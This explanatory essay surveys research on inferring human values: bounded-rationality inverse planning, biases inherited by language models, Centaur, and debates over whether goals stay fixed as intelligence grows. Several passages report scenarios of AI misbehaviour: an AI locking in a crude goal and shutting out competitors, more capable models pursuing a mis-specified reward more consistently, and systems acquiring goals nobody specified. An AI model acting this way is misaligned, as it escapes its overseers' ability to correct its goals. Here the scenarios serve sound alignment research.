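One of Taylor's arguments is that removing the limits on an agent's computation changes its wants as well as its skill at satisfying them. No real agent in a complicated world can follow Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility exactly, because the calculations are too large. Agents with limits must therefore have wants of some other form, such as rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. As they become more intelligent, they come under pressure to make their wants consistent. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C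 and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money.

That pressure may be weaker than it looks. Infante and colleagues point out that a person who never swaps anything can't lose money this way, even though no fixed ranking of the options explains their choices. And if Joe does become consistent, the argument doesn't determine whether he will consistently choose cake or fruit. This second point fits the view of Taylor, who doesn't expect everyone's values to converge.

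Taylor's model of such a mind is logical induction, a method developed at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. When a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from a given set of axioms, the method keeps adjusting its probability to fit its other beliefs, but the axioms don't determine where that probability settles. These probabilities therefore differ both from fixed goals and from beliefs that every good reasoner would come to share. Taylor extends this to values by analogy, partly because a change in an agent's beliefs can offset a change in its utilities, leaving its behaviour the same. Taylor says that the arguments on both sides fall short of mathematical rigour.

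Another argument, which Taylor makes, is that greater intelligence generally brings more realistic concepts, and so disturbs goals that agents had stated in the old ones. Suppose a farmer wants to keep the spirit of the river content, and then learns enough science to stop believing in the spirit. The farmer might now want clean water, or want to keep up the old ceremonies, or stop caring about the river. The science doesn't determine which of these best fits what the farmer wanted all along.

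The obvious repair is for the agent to match every situation described in the new terms to one described in the old terms, and value it the same way. People often do this without effort. For example, those who learn that tables are mostly empty space still want tables. MIRI researchers have tried to find a general method for this translation, but Taylor considers the results unsatisfactory and would give up this argument if someone found a good method.

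Defenders of fixed goals can also say that the farmer always wanted a good harvest and only changed a belief about how to get one. That may be true of this farmer, but Taylor doubts that it is true of every change, because people form their values partly by talking and reflecting. Someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading Peter Singer may have discovered what they always cared about or started to care about something new, and their brain may not contain a separate store of values that would settle which.

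One reader asked Taylor how much this changes in practice, since Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition already allowed for values that develop. In practice, if no part of a person stays the same as their intelligence grows, an AI can't copy an unchanging part and improve everything around it, so it has to decide which changes the person would accept.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts Taylor's point and, following the philosopher Nick Land, argues that goals also tend to change towards valuing intelligence for its own sake. An AI that only wants paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts as its understanding grows. The essay argues that this puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that simply seek greater ability, so competition should favour the rivals. It concedes that an AI with a crude goal might win early and shut out all competition,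 and that its argument would be much less comforting if such an AI could lock in its goal.

A commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt. The essay also lists results that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training goals while their concepts change, but it doesn't report a test of this.

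Winning a competition isn't a reason to approve of a mind, even if the essay is right about which minds would win. If a parent learned that a version of them without limits would care mainly about becoming more intelligent, and much less about their children, the parent would have a good reason not to become that version or let an AI act on its wishes.

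## Do models that keep the limits recover people's goals better?

An AI can infer what a person wants using a model that includes the person's limits. Such a model allows for the possibility that someone is failing to get what they want rather than wanting something else. In tests, these models usually identify goals better than models that assume perfect planning, provided they include the right limits. But most of the tests use simulated people, or compare the model's conclusions with other people's guesses.

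### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning starts from a person's behaviour and works back to their reward function, R, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

To calculate P(behaviour | R), the probability that someone with wants R would act this way, the AI has to assume a planner, which is a model of how people act on their wants. Any assumptions the AI makes about human error are part of this planner.

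The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, in which the chance of an action a depends on its value to the person, V(a):

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × V(a))

When β is 0, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the more reliably they choose the best option. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists reached the same formula separately. They usually attribute the apparent randomness to things the person knows and the observer doesn't. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Christiano thought a simple model of error could be good enough for this kind of problem.

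In the noisy-choice model, errors go in every direction and serious ones are rare, but many human errors go the same way each time. Suppose someone wants to get up at six but presses the snooze button on eight mornings out of ten. An AI considers two possibilities: that getting up is worth 1 more to them than staying in bed, or that it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, the chance of snoozing is 27% if they want to get up and 73% if they want to stay in bed. Each snooze multiplies the odds that they want to stay in bed by e, or about 2.7, and each early start divides them by the same amount. After ten mornings the odds are e⁶, or about 400 to 1, in favour of the wrong answer. After thirty mornings at the same rate, they are about 66 million to 1.

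Now suppose the AI knows that while the alarm is ringing, a warm bed has an extra pull of 2.4 that the person doesn't endorse. If they want to get up, staying in bed outweighs getting up by 1.4, and they snooze 80% of the time. If they want to stay in bed, it outweighs getting up by 3.4, and they snooze 97% of the time. The same ten mornings now favour the right answer by about 8 to 1. Treating the pull as a mistake rather than a want is a normative assumption, which the AI can't justify from the mornings alone.

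### Impatience and short plans

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to model such mistakes. Its simulated people could have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. They could also be impatient in a way that made them change their minds. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead of waiting another day for the $110.

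In one example, a diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without this kind of impatience inferred that the diner preferred doughnuts and accounted for the café visit as noise. The model with impatience gave a 59% chance that the diner preferred the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the diner preferred the café. That is close to an even split, and nobody could check the answer with the diner, who was simulated.

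*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planning a few steps, acting, and then planning again. One of its simulated agents wants a blue gem in a maze and wastes its first key on a nearby door before collecting the two other keys it needs. A perfect planner would never do this, but the model can explain it as the result of a short plan to reach the blue gem. Over ten routes, the model's guesses about the goal correlated at 0.89 with those of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-choice model. When an agent turned back for a key it had missed, the observers changed their guesses about its goal. The noisy-choice model's guesses tended not to change, because it treats undoing a step as a likely accident.

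A more recent study used real behaviour and found a smaller advantage. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In their model, how far people look ahead can vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of actions on the road and 71.8% on the highway, while a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9% and 62.9%.

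But the two methods largely agreed about what people wanted. The rewards they inferred had a correlation of about 0.75 for the road and 0.86 for the highway. Two runs of the standard method had a correlation of about 0.85 for the road and 0.83 for the highway, so on the highway, adding limited foresight changed the rewards no more than rerunning the standard method did. A program that copied people without inferring any reward predicted best, with 68.9% and 79.4%. Better prediction is therefore weak evidence of a better account of someone's goals. The comparison also doesn't show which inferred reward was closer to what the participants would have said they wanted.

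### Overlooking an option

People also plan with simplified pictures of their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food chain. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realize is unlocked. So she gets her coffee at the chain, and an observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that she likes the chain better.

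To test this, the researchers used mazes containing blocks with gaps that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either knew about the gaps or treated each block as solid, and preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one. That made four scenarios, each with a route through three mazes. A standard model inferred only the reward, assuming that every walker knew about the gaps. A joint model inferred the reward R and the walker's picture of the maze M together:

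P(R, M | route) is proportional to P(route | R, M) × P(R, M)

In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but didn't know about the gaps, and reached it in only one of the three mazes. The joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink, while the standard model gave a high probability to a preference for yellow. Of 100 people who watched the routes, 70% got this scenario right, and at least 98% got each of the others right. Across the scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the standard model's. These correlations cover only four scenarios, and most of the difference comes from the hardest one.

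*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to driving. Its simulated driver chooses which objects to think about by weighing how useful they are to notice against the effort of tracking them. The driver can also be biased. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to ignore ice.

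The first experiment used a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, and driving on ice sent the car sideways 40% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover the biases from 125 drives each. They recovered the biases well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Ignoring a parked car loses so many points that drivers tend to notice it whatever their bias, which makes the bias hard to infer from their behaviour.

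They then compared their method with standard inverse reinforcement learning on 100 drives by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The standard method assumes that the driver sees everything, so it could explain the drives only by adjusting the reward for driving on ice, the amount of random error, or how much future rewards counted. Even the best combination of these settings fitted the drives badly. The driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed one, largely avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach its destination.

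In the last experiment, 215 simulated drivers with different biases drove through ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads. About 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases reliably. This was a favourable test, because the researchers generated the driving from the same model that they used to interpret it. They also supplied the drivers' goals and used the model to estimate only what the drivers had overlooked. Recovering both goals and oversights at once from real drivers is still to be done.

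### People who are still finding out what they like

Some people act against their preferences because they don't know them yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. The study is mathematical and compares what an AI can learn from two kinds of learner.

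One kind, a "no-regret" learner, gradually stops losing anything by choosing badly. After T choices, the learner's regret is

T × V(best option) − the sum of V(option chosen) over the T choices

and regret divided by T shrinks towards zero. An AI can serve this viewer well by recommending whatever they chose last time. On a scale where the best film is worth at most 1, its total loss is at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's own regret. But no method can guarantee to learn how much the viewer likes each genre. For any method, there is some no-regret learner for whom its total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices. A viewer who has settled on thrillers may hardly watch anything else, so their choices can't show whether comedies are a close second or something they hate.

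The other kind of learner keeps making noisy choices, but based on increasingly accurate estimates of what they like. Here an AI can estimate the strength of a preference from how often the viewer chooses each option:

V(a) − V(b) = (1/β) × ln(times they chose a / times they chose b)

If a viewer watches 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries, and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 0.7 more to the viewer than comedies and 1.8 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. But the AI has to know β, because if β were 2, the same record would imply preferences half as strong.

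### What mistakes reveal

The AI therefore learns more from the viewer who never stops making noisy choices than from the one who settles on the best option. Chan, Critch and Dragan argue more generally in *Human irrationality* (2021) that if an AI knows how someone is irrational, it may learn more about their goals from their behaviour than it could if they were perfectly rational.

A perfectly rational person gets up every morning whether getting up is worth 1 more than staying in bed or 10 more. Someone who feels a pull of exactly 2.4 towards the snooze button, but otherwise chooses perfectly, gets up only if getting up is worth over 2.4 more than staying in bed. An AI that knows about the pull can therefore use their mornings to tell a strong wish to get up from a weak one. Evans and colleagues found something similar with a diner who walked towards a café but stopped at a doughnut shop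 on the way. If temptation was the cause, the diner must have valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

This benefit depends on getting the size of the limit right. Suppose the pull is really 2.4 but the AI assumes it is 1. The AI then expects a person who wants to get up to snooze half the time, and one who wants to stay in bed to snooze 88% of the time. Under those assumptions, eight snoozes in ten mornings favour the goal of staying in bed by about 5 to 1. The AI infers the wrong goal because it underestimated the pull, even though it identified the right kind of mistake.

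Rane and colleagues give a formula for how much harm a wrong model of someone's picture of the task could do. It limits the difference in performance between an AI that allows for the person's picture and one that wrongly assumes they plan with the true facts:

difference ≤ γ × R_max × D / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the person's beliefs are from the facts, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, the limit becomes 110 times as large. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, but this increase suggests that misunderstanding people's beliefs could do more damage when an AI infers their career goals than when it infers how they want to cross a road.

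Making the AI less certain doesn't solve this. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), that an AI should stay uncertain about the reward. This uncertainty can stop it from concluding that people want emojis everywhere because they liked a few. But Dragan added that uncertainty doesn't help when people's feedback is systematically biased. In the snooze example, the AI started out completely undecided, and the evidence still led it to the wrong answer.

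An AI given a list of every known human bias might still lack an important one. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), looked at learning people's biases from data along with their preferences. But the same data can fit several combinations of biases and preferences. Someone who wants to get up by a margin of 1 but feels a pull of 2.4 toward staying in bed will snooze exactly as often as someone who wants to stay in bed by a margin of 1.4 and feels no pull. This is a simple case of the theorem that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function. Putting the alarm clock across the room the night before would be useful evidence that someone wants to get up, but only if the AI assumes that people judge better at bedtime than at six in the morning.

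### A forgiving standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose supplying the missing assumption with resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited thinking power. An AI that expects people's mistakes to come from saving time and effort can discount the explanation that someone is choosing what they want least. It can also predict biases that nobody has listed yet. They call this standard "forgiving" because it interprets people as rational while allowing for mistakes. It gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, so putting the alarm clock across the room counts for more than pressing the snooze button.

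Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may avoid the problem of several goals fitting the same behaviour. It should help with the perverse account. It probably helps less with the warm bed, because the person isn't staying there to avoid thinking. And in the four-card task, different combinations of goals and levels of mental effort could explain the same choice.

The proposal also brings back some idealization by connecting people's preferences with how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Even then, someone like Joe in the cafeteria may have no settled preference for an AI to recover.

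More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences capture what people value at all. A standard reward function adds up a reward for each moment, which makes it hard to express the value of keeping a promise, because today's action keeps a promise only if someone made one earlier. A utility function over whole histories can include the promise, but it still requires that a person can rank any two options. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal.

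Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct preferences from reasons. Two donors may both prefer a local food bank to a national charity, one because it is local and the other because it wastes less money. If a more efficient national charity appears, the donors will probably disagree about it. An AI that recorded only their first preference couldn't predict what either would endorse next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in stages. People first judge the options by several standards, such as helpfulness or beauty, then weigh those judgements against each other and decide. If they can't weigh the judgements, the model leaves the preference open.

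In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They make the related objection that AI research has long used idealized rational agents as a substitute for a deep understanding of what people value. Their sample probably overstates the pattern, because they chose papers that cite four well-known works, most of them about training AI on human feedback or preferences. But the objection also applies to many models that include human limits, because an agent built to maximize utility still does so when a researcher gives it a poor memory.

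### Understanding a person and reasoning like one

An AI can use a model that includes the limits of human reasoning to understand people without reasoning that way itself. It should know that a driver may overlook ice, so that it doesn't conclude from a skid that the driver wanted to skid. When the AI is driving, it should look out for the ice. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that their staged account describes how people decide and is not a design for AI systems.

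An AI that uses human limits only to infer a goal, and then plans without them, may still search hard for ways to achieve the wrong goal. It lacks the protection that staying close to human play offered in Diplomacy. If it is 89% sure that someone wants to get up, as in the snooze example, it could reasonably ring a second alarm, but it would need better evidence before arranging their life around early mornings.

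A person's limits also matter when they have to judge the AI's work. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model an assistant that suggests changes to something a user is making, such as a computer program. The user may reject a change because it is bad or because it is too hard to check. In their model, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × burden)))

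where gain is how much better the result would be for the user, burden grows with the size of the change, ρ is how much that burden puts the user off, and κ is how decisively they respond. One of their examples has κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, a gain equal to the size of the change, and a burden equal to its square. The last column below measures how much the user's answer would tell the assistant about ρ.

| Size of change | Gain | ρ × burden | Chance of acceptance | Information about ρ |
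|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 4.5 |

The most informative suggestion is one the user will probably reject. An assistant designed only to get quick approval would keep making small suggestions and learn little about how much the user can check. Zhu and colleagues' assistant instead plans two suggestions ahead, considering what it would learn from each possible answer. In simulations where the burden of checking was the main obstacle, it did better than assistants that ignored that burden or planned only one suggestion ahead.

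The assistant in this study doesn't share the user's difficulty in checking changes, but it must account for that difficulty. Otherwise it would take a programmer's refusal of a large rewrite as a sign that they disliked the code, when they may only have lacked the time to read it.

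## What do AI systems trained on human behaviour inherit?

Developers of today's leading AI systems start with a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, rather than a competence model of human reasoning. They train a language model to predict the next word in this text, then give this "base model" further training, known as post-training, to make it useful. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, some post-training rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Developers also increasingly reward success on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

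An AI that reasons like an idealized human should keep people's goals without their errors. AI systems trained on human text are relevant to that hope because the text contains both goals and errors, along with norms about how to behave, and post-training strongly discourages some of the errors. Researchers can therefore study what else changes when those errors are removed.

### Which errors survive training

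Early language models made many of the same mistakes as people. *CogBias* (2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found human-like biases in these models, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards itself. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes such biases mainly to the first stage of training, on text, and to a lesser extent to chance.

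In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences to models from 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two. But larger and newer models also answered the preference questions more like people do. Claude 2 gave the usual human answer to one of the six, and the newer Claude 3 Opus gave it to four.

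In a classic preference problem, you receive $1,000 and choose between a guaranteed extra $500 and a coin toss for another $1,000. In another version, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for sure and a coin toss to lose either $1,000 or nothing. Both versions offer a choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure thing in the first version and the coin toss in the second, though many would probably want to change one answer if they saw the two side by side.

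Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human approval made the models' preferences more like people's. If so, the models may have learned some habits from their raters, whether or not the raters would defend those habits on reflection.

Training models to reason step by step helps them use evidence more than it helps them find it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, 2026) used a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then says which one is different. By Bayes' rule, seeing red once raises the probability that a button is the different one from 25% to 37.5%. The best strategy wins 67.8% of games, while people won about 61%, roughly the same as the best models.

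Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with both less and more reasoning. More reasoning reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced the losses from pressing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. With more reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. An assistant needs both skills, because it has to find out what someone wants before it can use the answer.

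Some human biases are reversed in AI systems. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven reasoning models for six biases. Anchoring still ran in the human direction, but four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction in every model. The reversal is best established for framing, the effect of describing the same option in a different way. People tend to like a treatment more when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A model with the reversed bias would like it more when told that 10% die. An ideal reasoner would treat the two descriptions alike, so the reversal is itself a bias and not simply the loss of a human limit.

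A model may make human-like choices for different reasons than people do. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4, to choose between cheaper and better versions of products like jam. Some prompts encouraged the model to treat the purchase as a pleasure and others as a chore. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the better product when the prompt suggested pleasure, and people shift in the same direction.

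According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues were testing, this happens because people in a mood for pleasure care more about quality and less about price. They could measure these two changes in ten of the models by varying prices and quality slightly. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% showed the opposite of both. This comparison depends on the theory being right about people. Still, larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to context, and reasoning step by step sometimes made models more sensitive, when we would expect it to help if the cause were too little thinking.

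### Do models know how irrational people are?

An assistant also needs to know what errors people make, even if it no longer makes them itself. In 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems that each offered two gambles (*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, 2025). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what the people had done.

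Another experiment tested how the models infer preferences from choices. Someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others presumably likes it a lot, while someone who takes it over a single other sweet may like it only slightly more. GPT-4o ranked 47 choices by how strong a preference each revealed, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People make these inferences as if others were nearly perfectly rational, so the model had picked up their mistake. An assistant with this habit would conclude that someone who pressed the snooze button every morning wanted to stay in bed.

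Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two jobs, one to act as people expect and another to simulate what people do.

Newer models also seem to be poor guides to human behaviour, and post-training is partly responsible. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, 2026) collected nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions, and the base model predicted people better in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.14 standard deviations for models trained to reason, but it seems to be growing. For models trained to follow instructions, it was 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

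The difference was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. That fits the earlier finding about gambles. But the newer result only partly confirms that finding, because a model can predict people badly without overestimating how rational they are, as the reversed biases show.

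*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) reports one exception, in which reasoning models came closer than other models to people's judgements of how unfamiliar board games would turn out. This may be because people are fairly good at judging such games, so a model that gets better at judging them also becomes more like people.

### Centaur

Post-training can also make a model more like people, if developers reward that. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on over 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

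The researchers tested Centaur on people left out of its training data. They scored it by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64). Psychologists' specialized models scored 0.56 (about 57%), and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%). Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had kept logical reasoning out of its training.

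Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to predict these too if they were in its training data. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found Centaur recalling too many digits and giving superhuman reaction times.

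Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order to answer J every time. Centaur should then have predicted J throughout, but it still predicted people's real choices better than the specialized models did. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. The test is a little unfair because the earlier answers showed that the person wasn't obeying the order. Centaur also predicted choices better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them.

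Centaur's lack of an explanation for human behaviour matters more than its predictive accuracy if an AI is meant to act as people would endorse. A psychologist's model of memory includes an explicit limit, which a researcher can raise to see what the person would do with a better memory. Centaur has no separate part for that limit. If it correctly predicted that a tired person adding a column of numbers would write 183 instead of 193, the prediction would not show that the person wanted the correct total.

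### Norms and goals

Language models seem to learn some human norms from their training text. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave GPT-4 and three other models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Like most people, the models generally put humans before pets and larger groups before smaller ones, though their preferences tended to be stronger. *Rationality Check!* (2025) found that language models are more inclined to cooperate than people are, and differ less from one another than people do.

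These findings are fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier claims about how closely these judgements match people's don't hold up. People's views on whom a car should spare don't normally depend on how the options are labelled, so a model whose answer does can hardly have inherited those views.

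Models may also resemble people less when they have to pick their own goals. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what to practise in a learning game. Every model's choices differed more from those of the most similar person than one person's choices typically did. Here too, asking the models to reason step by step improved their learning but did little to make their choices more human. The stakes were low, though, and nobody expects a model to share a person's preferences about what to practise.

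### Slips or a wrong goal?

When a person adds a column wrongly, they usually had the right goal and slipped. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of AI systems are like this, or whether they look like the steady pursuit of something else. They had models attempt the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

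Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose four people each add the same column of numbers four times, and the right total is 193.

| Person | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forgets a carry | 183, 183, 183, 183 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Pockets $10 each time | 183, 183, 183, 183 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
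| Forgets a carry half the time | 183, 193, 183, 193 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Slips in both directions | 183, 203, 183, 203 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this split suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on a single question, attempts that ran longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and sometimes less.

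Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Of the study's results, this is the closest to a system that has a sound goal but makes mistakes in pursuing it. The researchers think future AI failures may look like industrial accidents, as when an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted reading French poetry.

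But the split can't identify a goal by itself. In the table, the person who always forgets a carry has exactly the same figures as the thief. A thief who took the $10 only half the time would likewise have the same figures as the person who forgets half the time. That person wants the right total, yet half of their error counts as bias because their slips all go in the same direction. Many human errors go in one direction, as the snooze button example shows.

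The tasks also had clear right answers, which Hägele and colleagues believe the models had been trained to give. They therefore tested how well models pursue goals that were right to begin with. They worry that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will become the main source of error, since better models make fewer errors of every other kind. A more capable model would then pursue the wrong reward more consistently. The study used leading models from the summer of 2025. Developers have since built better ones, so its figures may not describe current systems.

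One remedy for slips is to average several attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts but does not change the bias. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an AI has already taken, such as sending an email.

### Faithfulness and ability

If someone could simulate a person closely enough to reproduce how they think, the simulation would have that person's goals. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, accepts this but doubts it will help. Gillen used to think language models were simulators of this kind, so a little extra training could turn them into powerful and safe assistants. Gillen now argues that developers aren't seriously trying to build simulations of people that stay accurate in new situations, and won't, because the systems would lose too much ability.

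To do difficult work such as original research, an AI has to get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. Gillen thinks it can do this only if it chooses actions because of where they will lead, which already involves having goals. A simulation of human reasoning would also have to stay faithful while it learned and reflected on itself, far from anything in its training data.

The evidence from post-training supports part of this. When developers trained models to give correct answers, the models became worse at predicting people. Centaur is evidence on the other side, because its makers report that training it to match people didn't lower its performance on standard tests of ability and improved it on some. But those tests are much easier than the work Gillen has in mind. Centaur only predicts choices in experiments, and nobody has tried to have it run a laboratory as a particular scientist would.

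One reader replied that a very capable AI needs to be able to work towards goals, but needn't have the same goal in every situation. Gillen answered that such a mixture of goals would be unstable, since a person who drops everything whenever they see ice cream gets less done and will try to stop doing it. The finding that larger models are not always more consistent is weak evidence against a strong pressure towards consistent goals, because it concerns scattered mistakes rather than whether a model's goals differ between situations.

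Another reader thought people may not need superhuman systems, since AI at about human level could do a lot of safety research. Gillen expected that even these systems would have goals nobody had specified precisely, and would be hard to direct towards a task as vague as making AI safe.

### An AI with its reasoning written down

Little of this evidence applies to an AI designed from an explicit cognitive model. In one possible design that Tenenbaum describes, a fairly small language model would translate what people say into probabilistic programs, which represent in code what might be true and how likely it is. A separate part would then apply Bayes' rule to those programs and choose the actions with the highest expected utility. Tenenbaum says that researchers have small-scale prototypes of the main pieces but are far behind the companies that scale up language models.

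An AI built on an idealized model of human reasoning would have only the biases that its designers included or that its approximations caused. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how it would behave from a language model that reacts to framing in the opposite way to people. The AI's designers could also look up its utility function to tell whether a missing $10 was due to an arithmetic mistake or theft, which no one can do from a language model's answers alone.

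Language models learn at least a rough version of human norms from their training text, without anyone having to list them. In Tenenbaum's account, people's utilities include their own pleasures and preferences, those of the people around them, social norms and moral frameworks. The designers of an explicit model would have to write all of this in themselves or find a reliable way for the AI to learn it.
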